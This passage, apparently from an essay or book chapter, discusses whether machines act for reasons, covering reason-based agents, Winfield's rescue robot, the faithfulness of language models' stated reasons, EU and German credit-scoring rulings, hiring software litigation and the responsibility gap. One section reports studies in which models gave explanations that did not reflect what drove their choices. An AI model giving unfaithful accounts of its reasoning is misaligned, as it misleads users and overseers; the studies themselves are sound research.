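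A smoke alarm passes the test, because it sounds when there is smoke and smoke is a good reason to leave a building, but nobody thinks the alarm acts for that reason. A person who runs from smoke responds to other reasons too. She would stop for someone trapped on the stairs, and would stay put if she knew the smoke was only from burnt toast. It is unclear how wide a range of reasons a machine would have to respond to, but a program that responds to three numbers is much closer to the alarm than to the person.

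### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) argues that a machine can't act for reasons. The paper raises two objections to autonomous weapons that would select and kill people. The first is that nobody can turn moral judgement into rules for a computer to follow. The second applies even to a weapon that always does what a good soldier would do. To act for a reason, an agent has to take something as a reason. Some philosophers think this requires a belief-like attitude that a consideration counts in favour of the act, while others think the consideration has to strike the agent as important when she thinks about acting. The paper argues that machines have neither attitude, so a weapon can't kill for the right reasons, and that it matters morally that whoever decides to kill a person does so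 for the right reasons.

Purves and colleagues support the last step with two imaginary soldiers. The first is a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group and joins the army when his country is justly defending itself against invaders from that group. He obeys every rule of war and kills only people he is permitted to kill. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him, or about sending the second soldier, a sociopath who fights by the rules but is unmoved by the moral reasons for them. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon would be like the sociopath. They think this objection always counts against such weapons, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

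A functionalist would deny that machines must lack these attitudes. The claim that they must is most plausible for the weapons Purves and colleagues had in mind, which had narrow abilities and couldn't play chess or pass as human in conversation. A language model can bring up a consideration, weigh it against others and drop it when someone rebuts it, so it is less obvious that it has nothing like a belief about what counts in favour of what. The version of the argument on which considerations must strike the agent is more secure, because being struck by a consideration seems to require experience.

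The comparison with soldiers is also questionable. The racist soldier has bad motives and the sociopath lacks good ones that people expect of him, whereas an avalanche has no motives and nobody complains that it kills for the wrong reasons. If the weapon is like an avalanche, the reasons that matter are those of the commander who sent it, and they may be excellent. Purves and colleagues could reply that a commander who releases such a weapon doesn't pick its targets. They think an autonomous landmine would face an objection that an ordinary one doesn't, because only the autonomous mine chooses whom to kill. But this reply is awkward for them, because it requires the machine to choose and they also hold that it can't choose for any reason. If it doesn't choose, its lack of reasons is no worse than the avalanche's.

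Even if the argument succeeds for weapons, it is weaker for loans. A refused applicant mostly cares whether the refusal was fair and whether she can appeal. Motives still matter in lending, since she might well object to a racist loan officer even if he applied the rules correctly. But a program's lack of motives would hardly insult her in the same way.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats the question as an engineering problem. Military robots will have to tell friend from foe, as soldiers do, and will sometimes make mistakes, so useful ones would need to respond properly when people blame them. An engineer could try to build such a robot without first settling whether it has attitudes.

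### An agent bound to stated reasons

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed a machine of roughly this kind. They start from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Their agent has to carry a package over a narrow bridge in a simulated grid as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto an occupied square of the bridge, it knocks the person there into the water. Rewards for fast delivery alone would give it no incentive to wait or to rescue anyone.

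So they add a module containing rules that link facts to obligations, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, wait". Some rules may rank above others. The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty. At every step, the module checks which rules apply and whether any action is compatible with all of them. If none is, a higher-ranked rule overrides a lower one. If the conflicting rules have no ranking, the module picks one consistent set of obligations at random. It then blocks every action that doesn't meet the obligations, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

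The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge", who may be a person or another program. Suppose that someone is drowning and someone else is standing in the way on the bridge. The agent has learned one rule that tells it to rescue and another that tells it to wait, but not which ranks higher. The module happens to pick waiting, which blocks the move towards the bridge, so the agent stands idle. The judge then reports that the agent should have attempted a rescue because a person was drowning. The agent now ranks rescuing above waiting, and the next time it goes to the rescue.

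The design connects three of the things that were separate in the pneumonia case. The fact that someone is drowning causes the agent to change course, through a rule that treats the fact as a reason to do so. An explanation taken from the rules will be accurate because the same rules stopped the agent from continuing its delivery. A tester can remove the drowning person and watch the agent return to its delivery. The loan program has no such structure. It gives weight to missed payments because they predict default, but it contains nothing about why that should count in favour of refusing anyone.

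Baum and colleagues distinguish actions supported by the reasons an agent has from actions supported by the reasons there are. The design by itself guarantees only the first kind, so the agent's reasons may be bad ones. If the judge taught the agent that asthma is a reason to send patients home, the agent would send them home. The designers also have to list the relevant facts and specify which moves count as a rescue. In the bridge example, the facts include whether anyone is on the bridge, but not how many people are. An agent that ranks rescuing first would therefore push five people into the water to reach one, unless someone gave it another fact and another rule.

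The 2024 paper left testing for later. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a first version and reports that it learned rules from feedback and kept to the obligations it derived. Dargasz also found limitations in the design and implementation, and discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities. The tests used small simulated worlds and a rule-based program as the judge, so they are evidence that the mechanism works, but not that it would work in a hospital.

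If acting for a reason requires only that something counted in favour of the act for the agent, this agent can fairly be said to have rescued someone for a reason. The claim is doubtful because the original reward is only for deliveries. The agent resembles an employee who helps a customer because the manager has locked every door except the one leading to the customer.

### Winfield's robot

In 2014, the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues published work on a robot that chose its moves by predicting their consequences. It was one of several small wheeled robots in an arena where one area counted as a hole. It had a destination to reach, and the other robots stood in for people who didn't know the hole was there. Every moment or so, it used an onboard simulation of itself and its surroundings to predict what would happen to it and the others after each possible next move. If the others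 would be equally safe whatever it did, it continued towards its destination while keeping itself safe. Otherwise, it chose the move that was least dangerous for them, which could mean driving into another robot's path to turn it away from the hole.

The robot did well when it had one stand-in to protect. When two headed for the hole at the same time, it saved one or occasionally both, but in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. It kept reassessing without a memory of what it had just decided, so it wavered between the two until it was too late.

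The robot passes the responsiveness test. It leaves its course only when someone else is in danger, and it does so because it predicts that they will be harmed. Winfield made only modest claims for the robot and called it an "ethical zombie".

In 2017, Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky criticised the publicity the experiment had received. They accept that computers make decisions, in the sense of choosing between options. But they argue that an ethical decision must be part of a process by which the agent develops ethical expertise, so it was misleading to suggest that the robot was making ethical decisions.

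The 14 failures fit their criticism well. A person who let two people fall because she couldn't make up her mind would probably think about it for years, and would act faster if it happened again. The robot would have started a thirty-fourth trial exactly as it started the first. If anyone learned anything about ethics, it was the researchers, who could see what had gone wrong and change the program.

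But the criterion is too narrow as a general account of ethical decisions. A dying woman who cuts her son out of her will makes an ethical decision, although she has no time left to become wiser. So does a man who decides by a few crude principles that he settled on at twenty and has never reconsidered. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky could say that the woman's decision draws on expertise she developed earlier, but this doesn't account for the man's decision, because he stopped developing expertise long ago.

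The criterion also has an odd consequence for machines. Suppose engineers copy the bridge agent after it has learned to put rescues first, and switch off learning in the copy. The original and the copy then see the same person drowning and carry out the same rescue because of the same rule. By this criterion, only the original could be making an ethical decision, since only the original can still develop. That difference sensibly bears on which machine may become more competent, but it is hard to believe that it settles whether a particular rescue was an ethical decision. The criterion seems better suited to deciding when researchers may advertise a machine as ethically skilled.

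### What language models say about their choices

Language models will give a reason for almost anything they do if asked. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats such an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's answer. The reason given in a faithful explanation can still be terrible, as it would have been for the pneumonia model, but an unfaithful explanation is little evidence of what reason, if any, the model acted on.

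Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this by supplying the information that the model's stated reason described as missing. The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. When asked which of two films had the director who died later, a small Llama model picked one film and rejected another, *The Hole in the Wall*. Its stated reason was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving 2010 as the year of the director's death and asked again. The sentence was false, but the stated reason was only that the information was missing. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original answer.

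The overall results are less clear. In one run with three models and 387 items, Rastogi compared the cases in which only one of the two sentences changed the model's choice. The sentence with the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one, with a wide margin of error (1.5 to 8.3). There was no reliable difference with three other models, or with the original three when they had six options instead of four. The strongest finding was that an irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when Rastogi added it to the option described as rejected in the model's output than to an option not mentioned there. Some of the apparent response to reasons may therefore be a response to any edit to the rejected option. In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile already contained the supposedly missing information. The models were small by current standards, so larger ones may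 do better.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their idea was that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They used 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, income and self-driving car dilemmas, where the two cases in a pair usually differed in at most two features. Other models saw the answer to one case and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

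gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own criteria that outsiders lack.

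But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle applies equally to both versions, so it doesn't explain why the choice changed. However, Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were systematically hiding social bias. In the income task, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex and race did not.

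The reasons a model gives for a choice seem to depend on whether it gives them before or after deciding. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about whom to save and asked for the reasoning either before or after the decision. Reasons given afterwards appealed more to consequences and less to duties or rights. Reasons given beforehand were more closely related to how often a model saved the larger group. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning done first is more faithful, although they say they can't establish causes. The order also changed the decisions. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first, so some of the later explanations were for different choices.

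Other experiments compare models' judgements of what is right with their answers about what they would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether they themselves would. The models predicted that people would often protect those close to them, but their answers about themselves stayed closer to their judgements of what is right. This is a kind of consistency, but the answers had no consequences, and an agent that could actually send the report might behave differently.

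*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and graded the reasoning on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from avoiding punishment to universal principles. Stated reasoning and choice of action were fairly strongly associated overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, such as Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-minded arguments for choices that the researchers considered typical of a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling and regard it as incoherent. That may be unfair, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons for acting, and the same act can have reasons at any stage. A man might steal a drug for his dying wife because he believes that life matters more than property, or because he fears what her family will do to him if he doesn't.

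The bank could run a version of Rastogi's test on its own agent. If the agent refuses an applicant, apparently because her file contains no proof of income, the staff can add a payslip and see whether the answer changes. They should also try adding an irrelevant document of the same length, such as an old gas bill. If that also gets her the loan, the missing payslip was probably not the reason for the refusal.

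## Whose decision it is when people act on a score

Even if the loan program had no reasons for refusing the woman with a score of 0.27, several people had reasons for the choices that led to her refusal letter. Most of them made those choices before she applied and may never hear of her.

### The people behind one refusal

Suppose the bank now has a loan officer sign each letter after the program prints it. At least five people or groups then contribute to the refusal.

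| Who | What they settled | How she might have got the loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The managers who chose what to predict | Three months without a payment counts as a default | Counting only loans that nobody ever repaid would probably have lowered her score |
| The staff who keep the records | Which past borrowers defaulted, and that she missed a payment | Without the missed payment, her score would have been 0.14 |
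| The head of risk, who set the cut-off | The program refuses at 0.20 or above | A cut-off of 0.30 would have let her through |
| The executives who bought the system | A program sorts the applications before any person reads them | They could have bought a different model, or none |
| The loan officer | The letter goes out | She could have read the file and torn the letter up |

This leaves two things that the machine settled and no person did. The learning algorithm set the weights, and the program then worked out which side of the cut-off this applicant falls on, which nobody at the bank knew beforehand. But settling something that no person had settled isn't enough to count as choosing, since a pair of scales does the same when it shows which of two parcels is heavier, and nobody thinks that scales choose.

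A loan officer's signature on a refusal doesn't show that she made the decision. If she reads the file, learns that the applicant was in hospital and still refuses, the decision is hers in the ordinary sense. If she would have signed whatever the computer recommended, her judgement made no difference to the result. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, suggests that people may follow a computer's recommendation because it seems rational or infallible, or because they want to minimise their own responsibility. He therefore thinks that many risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions.

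### A credit score as a decision

European judges faced this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

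The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has a special rule for automated decisions in Article 22. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, the judges divided the rule into three conditions:

- There is a decision.
- It is based solely on automated processing.
- It has legal effects on the person, or affects her in a similarly significant way.

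The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the third condition, the judges relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. They concluded that if a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

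SCHUFA argued that scoring was only a preparatory step and that the bank made the decision later. The judges rejected this mainly because it would leave applicants unable to get an explanation they had a right to. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not be the one deciding. The lender might have to explain its refusal but usually couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

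Scoring of this kind is therefore prohibited unless the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, as the judges' press office explained in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

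The ruling departs from the distinction that Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz draw between prediction and decision, because it counts a prediction as a decision when somebody relies on it heavily enough. Suppose SCHUFA sends an applicant's score to two banks. The first refuses everyone with a score like hers, while the second considers the score alongside many other documents and phones her. Oddly, SCHUFA has made an automated decision about her in the first case but probably not in the second, although its computers did the same thing in both. The ruling makes sense as a way of allocating duties, though not as a description of what the software does, because she needs protection from the score only where it settles what happens to her.

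### What the company has to explain

In the second European case, an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court held that this didn't explain her score. A second court, in Vienna, said the information even suggested that she was creditworthy. That court's expert wanted the agency to hand over the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the calculation.

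In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of such decisions. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data the company used and to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

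The bank in our example could not satisfy this by sending the woman its equation for z. It could tell her that she would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment. She could then check whether she had missed it, or explain that she was in hospital at the time. According to the press summary *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

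OQ's case then returned to the Wiesbaden Administrative Court, which ruled in late 2025 that SCHUFA's answer to her had been inadequate. The court required an individual account of how SCHUFA had produced her profile and told the data protection regulator to take action, according to a summary from the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland.

German courts still had to work out how an applicant could prove that a lender relied on her score, since she can't see how it made its decision. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for scores is strongly influenced by them, unless someone shows otherwise. A court in Bamberg accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a decision (PayTechLaw, *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*), but some higher courts were stricter.

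Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the question on 21 October 2026, in cases brought by four people who had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. A court in Dresden had ruled for them without establishing whether the scores had disadvantaged them. The federal judges sent the cases back because European law requires a significant disadvantage, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). But they made the disadvantage easier to prove. If SCHUFA sent a score to a company and the company rejected the person soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was decisive, as Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains. A new German law, due to take effect on 20 November 2026, will require SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not anybody has lost a contract.

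The presumption will sometimes be wrong, because a refusal that follows a score may have had another cause. It is still reasonable in a dispute where only one side has the evidence.

### Software that takes part in hiring

An American court has considered a similar question about job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and had been rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions.

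In July 2024 a federal judge, Rita Lin, allowed Mobley's main discrimination claims against Workday to continue. Under American employment law, an "agent" to whom an employer has handed part of its work can be liable. Screening applicants is traditionally part of that work, and Mobley alleged that Workday's tools rejected some applicants and passed others on. He had received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying, which made it plausible that no person had read his application. Lin distinguished such tools from a spreadsheet that sorts candidates by applying the employer's criteria by rote. She also saw nothing in the law that treats handing a task to software differently from handing it to a person.

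The "agent" in this argument is Workday, a company that can pay damages. The ruling requires only that the software play a meaningful part in the selection, not that it have intentions or choose anything. The contrast with a spreadsheet is also not clear-cut, because the loan program applies the bank's cut-off mechanically but got its weights from training, which puts it somewhere between a spreadsheet and the tools that Mobley described.

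The judge had to assume at this stage that Mobley's account of the software was true. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

### Legal tests of effect

Legislators have tried to define in advance which automated outputs need special rules. Most of their definitions depend on both how much is at stake and how much the output contributes to the decision.

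The EU's AI Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and sorting emergency calls. Moderating social media posts is not on the list. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks and some preparatory ones. But a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so the loan program couldn't use the exemption.

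Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, concerns "consequential" decisions, and California's privacy regulations concern "significant" ones. Both name areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care.

| Rule | How much must be at stake | What the machine must contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones | The decision is solely automated, which includes a score on which someone else draws strongly |
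| EU AI Act | The use is on the list | Some material influence on the outcome, or any profiling |
| California's regulations | Someone gets or is denied a loan, a home, a job or another listed good | The technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it |
| Colorado's Act of 2024 | A legal or similarly significant effect on access to a listed good, or on its cost or terms | The system makes the decision, or is a substantial factor in it |

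These rules are at different stages. Article 22 has applied since 2018. The AI Act is in force, but its duties for the listed high-risk uses did not yet apply as of October 2026. California's regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. Colorado's legislators postponed their Act in 2025, before it took effect.

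None of these tests depends on whether the machine chose freely. The first columns resemble the third condition of the working definition, that a choice may harm or benefit others, but they require a larger effect. A bad film recommendation affects someone but wouldn't pass any of the tests. The effect doesn't always have to be very large, since the Austrian courts applied the rules on automated decisions to the refusal of a €10 phone contract. Jones's scheme for grading moral intensity would put that refusal well below the loss of a home.

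The rules also have no counterpart to the condition that the agent chooses for reasons. The right to an explanation comes closest, but a company can satisfy it by describing how the system used a person's data, even if the system doesn't treat anything as a reason.

The rules in the last column include something like the voluntariness condition, but they apply it to people. Under California's regulations, a business keeps a person properly involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Most of this corresponds to Aristotle's requirements that a person know the particular circumstances and be able to refrain. When the loan officer lacks that knowledge or authority, the law regulates the program more strictly, but it doesn't treat the program as having acted freely.

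### How often people overrule a score

How often people use their authority to overrule a score varies a great deal. From 2014, job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The clerks may have agreed with most of the profiles, but they would probably have changed more if they had reviewed each one carefully.

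Judges who set bail in the United States overrule algorithms much more readily. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined whether they were right to. This is hard to measure because nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have misbehaved, just as banks can't tell how refused applicants would have done. The economists partly solved this by comparing judges who had received similar cases more or less by chance. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information it lacked.

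So a person can have real control over a decision and use it badly. Those judges controlled their decisions in a way that the Polish clerks may not have, but for most defendants this did not make the decisions more accurate.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores they saw wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Staff evidently weren't accepting the scores automatically.

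The bank could test its loan officer in the same way. If it put false scores on a few files and checked her letters before they went out, it would learn whether she notices. How often she agrees with the model's real scores is a poorer guide, because a careful officer would also agree with a good model most of the time.

### One choice or a hundred

Another difference is that the loan officer deals with one applicant, whereas the head of risk picks a rule for thousands. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that this difference can change which choice is reasonable. She assumes that machines such as self-driving cars aren't morally responsible themselves and act as proxies for people. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear whom a machine is acting for. It might stand in for a "low-level" agent, such as its user or the person whose job it took over, or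 for a "high-level" one, such as a designer or regulator who controls many machines at once.

Thoma's main example is a computer that coordinates rescues and can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and an equal chance of saving nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 lives on average, so a machine that maximises the expected number of lives saved will always choose it. Many people in charge of a single rescue would prefer to be sure of saving someone, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

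Now suppose a designer has to settle 100 such cases at once, all with the same options and independent outcomes. Always taking the safe option saves exactly 100 people. Always taking the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. From the designer's position, the safe option looks unreasonably cautious.

No single program can satisfy both points of view. If the computer copies a good human coordinator's caution, more people will almost certainly die overall. If it follows the designer's reasoning, it will sometimes save nobody when it could have saved someone for certain, and the coordinator who works with it may find that hard to accept. The Moral Machine is a website that collected the public's answers to crash dilemmas for self-driving cars. In a shorter article, Thoma criticises it for assuming without argument that the single case is the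 right one to ask about.

The strength of the designer's argument depends on the odds and the number of cases. Thoma also considers a version in which the risky rescue has only a 34% chance of saving three people. It still saves slightly more people on average than the safe option, at 1.02 per case, but over 100 cases it has about a 46% chance of saving fewer. The designer would need roughly 27,000 cases to bring that chance down to 1%. A regulator might have that many, but a single rescue service probably wouldn't.

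The bank's cut-off already reflects the high-level view, because it is set to minimise the expected cost of each decision, regardless of how widely the outcomes vary. But loans, unlike Thoma's cases, are not independent of one another. If a bank lends to 1,000 people who each have a 15% chance of default, it can expect about 150 defaults, and if defaults were independent it would almost never see more than 200. A recession that doubled everyone's risk would bring about 300. So even someone considering all the loans together has a reason for caution that the designer of the rescue computer lacks.

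Thoma thinks the moral proxy problem counts against the popular view that designers and users share responsibility for what a machine does. It seems unfair to blame users for a choice that makes sense only from the designer's position, or to blame designers for the total number of deaths that result from a level of caution they copied from users. This is persuasive if designers and users are supposed to answer for the same thing, but they could answer for different things. The head of risk could be responsible for the cut-off's effects across all applicants, and the loan officer for ignoring a hospital letter in one file. Thoma would still be right that somebody has to choose one of the two perspectives before anyone can write the program.

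### Whether responsibility can go missing

Dividing responsibility in this way assumes that there is enough of it to go round. The philosopher Andreas Matthias denied this in 2004, in an article on what he called the responsibility gap. His argument was roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know how it will behave and has enough control over it.
2. Some machines go on learning while in use, so that they come to follow rules that nobody wrote and nobody could have predicted.
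3. Neither the makers nor the operators of such a machine have enough control over what it does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.

So when such a machine harms someone, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. Matthias thought that society would have to accept this or give up such machines, and he didn't think it would give them up.

The loan program is a poor example of the gap, because anyone with the formula can work out what it will do. The neural networks in the pneumonia project are a better example, although they didn't go on learning in use, and their case suggests a reply to Matthias. The researchers kept them away from patients because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Much like Aristotle's drunken offenders, the researchers would have been to blame for the result if they had used the networks anyway, even though they couldn't have said in advance which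 patients would suffer.

This reply works when somebody took an unreasonable risk. It doesn't cover a company that tests a learning machine thoroughly, has good evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than people do, and then sees it injure someone in a way nobody foresaw. Perhaps nobody is to blame. But the same is true of many accidents with ordinary machines, and the law can still require someone to pay. Thoma mentions that German law makes individual users liable for damage caused by parking sensors, although those users didn't help design them. Another possibility, which she takes from Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, is to hold all users of a type of machine responsible together, because luck partly determines whose machine ends up in a dangerous situation.

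Paying is not the same as being to blame, as a defender of Matthias could point out. An injured person may want someone to answer for what happened as well as a cheque, and a fund paid for by all users wouldn't provide that. In lending and hiring, though, responsibility more often gets lost because several people each had some control and each can point to someone else. SCHUFA pointed to the banks, and the banks couldn't explain a score they hadn't calculated. Nothing about SCHUFA's scores was beyond human control, yet OQ spent years trying to find out how the company had arrived at hers.

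## Whether moral stakes call for moral reasoning in the machine

The bank's staff can plan for a program's effects only as far as they can foresee them. Many machine ethicists doubt that designers can foresee enough, and conclude that the machines themselves should reason about right and wrong. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Machines increasingly work where they can harm people.
2. Harm to people is a moral matter.
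3. So these machines need moral reasoning.

Scheutz concludes that unless society bans autonomous robots, which he thinks unrealistic, "the only way to minimize human harm" is "to build morally competent robots". He argues that built-in precautions, such as obstacle avoidance, work only in situations that the designers imagined. Robots will end up in other situations, and a robot that can't detect that it has hurt someone can't learn to avoid doing it again.

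His examples support this unevenly. The vacuum cleaner that starts up with a cat on it doesn't detect the cat, so it needs a better sensor, and reasoning about the duty not to frighten animals wouldn't help. The care robot has all the relevant facts and must still either disobey its orders or leave a patient in pain. The case for moral reasoning depends on situations like the care robot's, and the possibility of harm doesn't show that a machine will face them.

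### The therapy dog

Taken literally, the inference from moral stakes to moral reasoning covers far too many machines, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). Factory robots can kill people, so they would need moral reasoning. Harm also includes the misuse of personal data, which can stop someone from getting a mortgage, so an internet-connected fridge or kettle would need it too.

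They then distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog works with frail people in a care home, where a badly behaved dog could do real damage. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody demands that it reason about ethics.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins next present machine ethicists with a dilemma. Suppose robots will inevitably work in places such as hospitals and battlefields. People will either give these robots a moral role or not. If machine ethicists say the robots will have a moral role, they have to show that this is inevitable too. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it isn't, because some machines already do useful work in such places while people make the moral decisions. One example is a program that listens to emergency calls and advises the operator. If the robots won't have a moral role, there is little new to study,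 since hospitals have for years had machines without one, such as microwaves and coffee machines.

The argument about moral roles has a gap. One machine without a moral role shows that not every machine in a hospital needs one. But most machine ethicists predict only that some machines will have moral roles, and a single example doesn't refute that. Still, a prediction that people will build something isn't a reason to build it, so the gap doesn't help the machine ethicists' case much.

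Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object that machine ethicists reduce ethics to safety. Sensors in lift doors and guards on lawnmowers prevent harm without anyone having to teach the machines morality. Machine ethicists who only want to prevent harm should call their machines safe robots, and those who want more should explain what makes a machine moral as well as safe.

Another familiar precaution is to restrict where people use a machine, such as by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this also deals with unpredictability. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, can't predict its next move, but this isn't a concern because it can only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on the sale of robots that their makers claim can reason ethically.

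### What machine ethicists concede

Eight researchers and commentators reply in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), mostly in separate contributions, and they concede a good deal. The Andersons reply "Fair enough" to the distinction between situation and role, and they would keep people in charge wherever there is no agreement about what is right. But they consider it inevitable that machines will act autonomously in ways that matter ethically and will need ethics. This is close to the original inference with autonomy added, so they still have to explain why autonomy makes the difference.

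Fabio Fossa, another contributor, argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, then handing the whole task to an autonomous machine also hands over a moral role. The program that advises emergency operators has no such role because people still do the essential part of the job. A self-driving car does have one because its purpose is to free people from the whole task of driving. Fossa sees three options: ban such cars, build them without addressing the moral side of driving, or build them to take moral considerations into account. He prefers the last, though he regards the resulting car as a tool that satisfies people's moral expectations, not as a moral agent like a person.

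Alejandro Rosas thinks that some tasks don't require moral reasoning even when they are fully automated. A cash machine follows rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The rules come from ethical principles, such as honesty, but only the programmers use those principles. Rosas thinks the same approach works for any machine that deals with a limited range of facts and a manageable set of moral rules. Moral reasoning becomes necessary when machines can learn about any subject and act freely in the world, since no programmer could then write all the rules. Erica Neely similarly expects general-purpose machines to need moral reasoning, and doubts that people will refrain from building them.

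Adam Poulsen defends moral reasoning for some narrower machines, including care robots. He says that if a therapy dog could understand each resident's values and act on them, residents would have a better experience. That may be true, but it shows only that moral reasoning could be useful, not that it is necessary, which was the point in dispute. Some residents may also like the dog because it doesn't judge how they live. Poulsen himself wouldn't give moral reasoning to a surgical robot or to a breathalyser that stops drunk people from driving, because it could interfere with their main purpose.

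### When safety isn't enough

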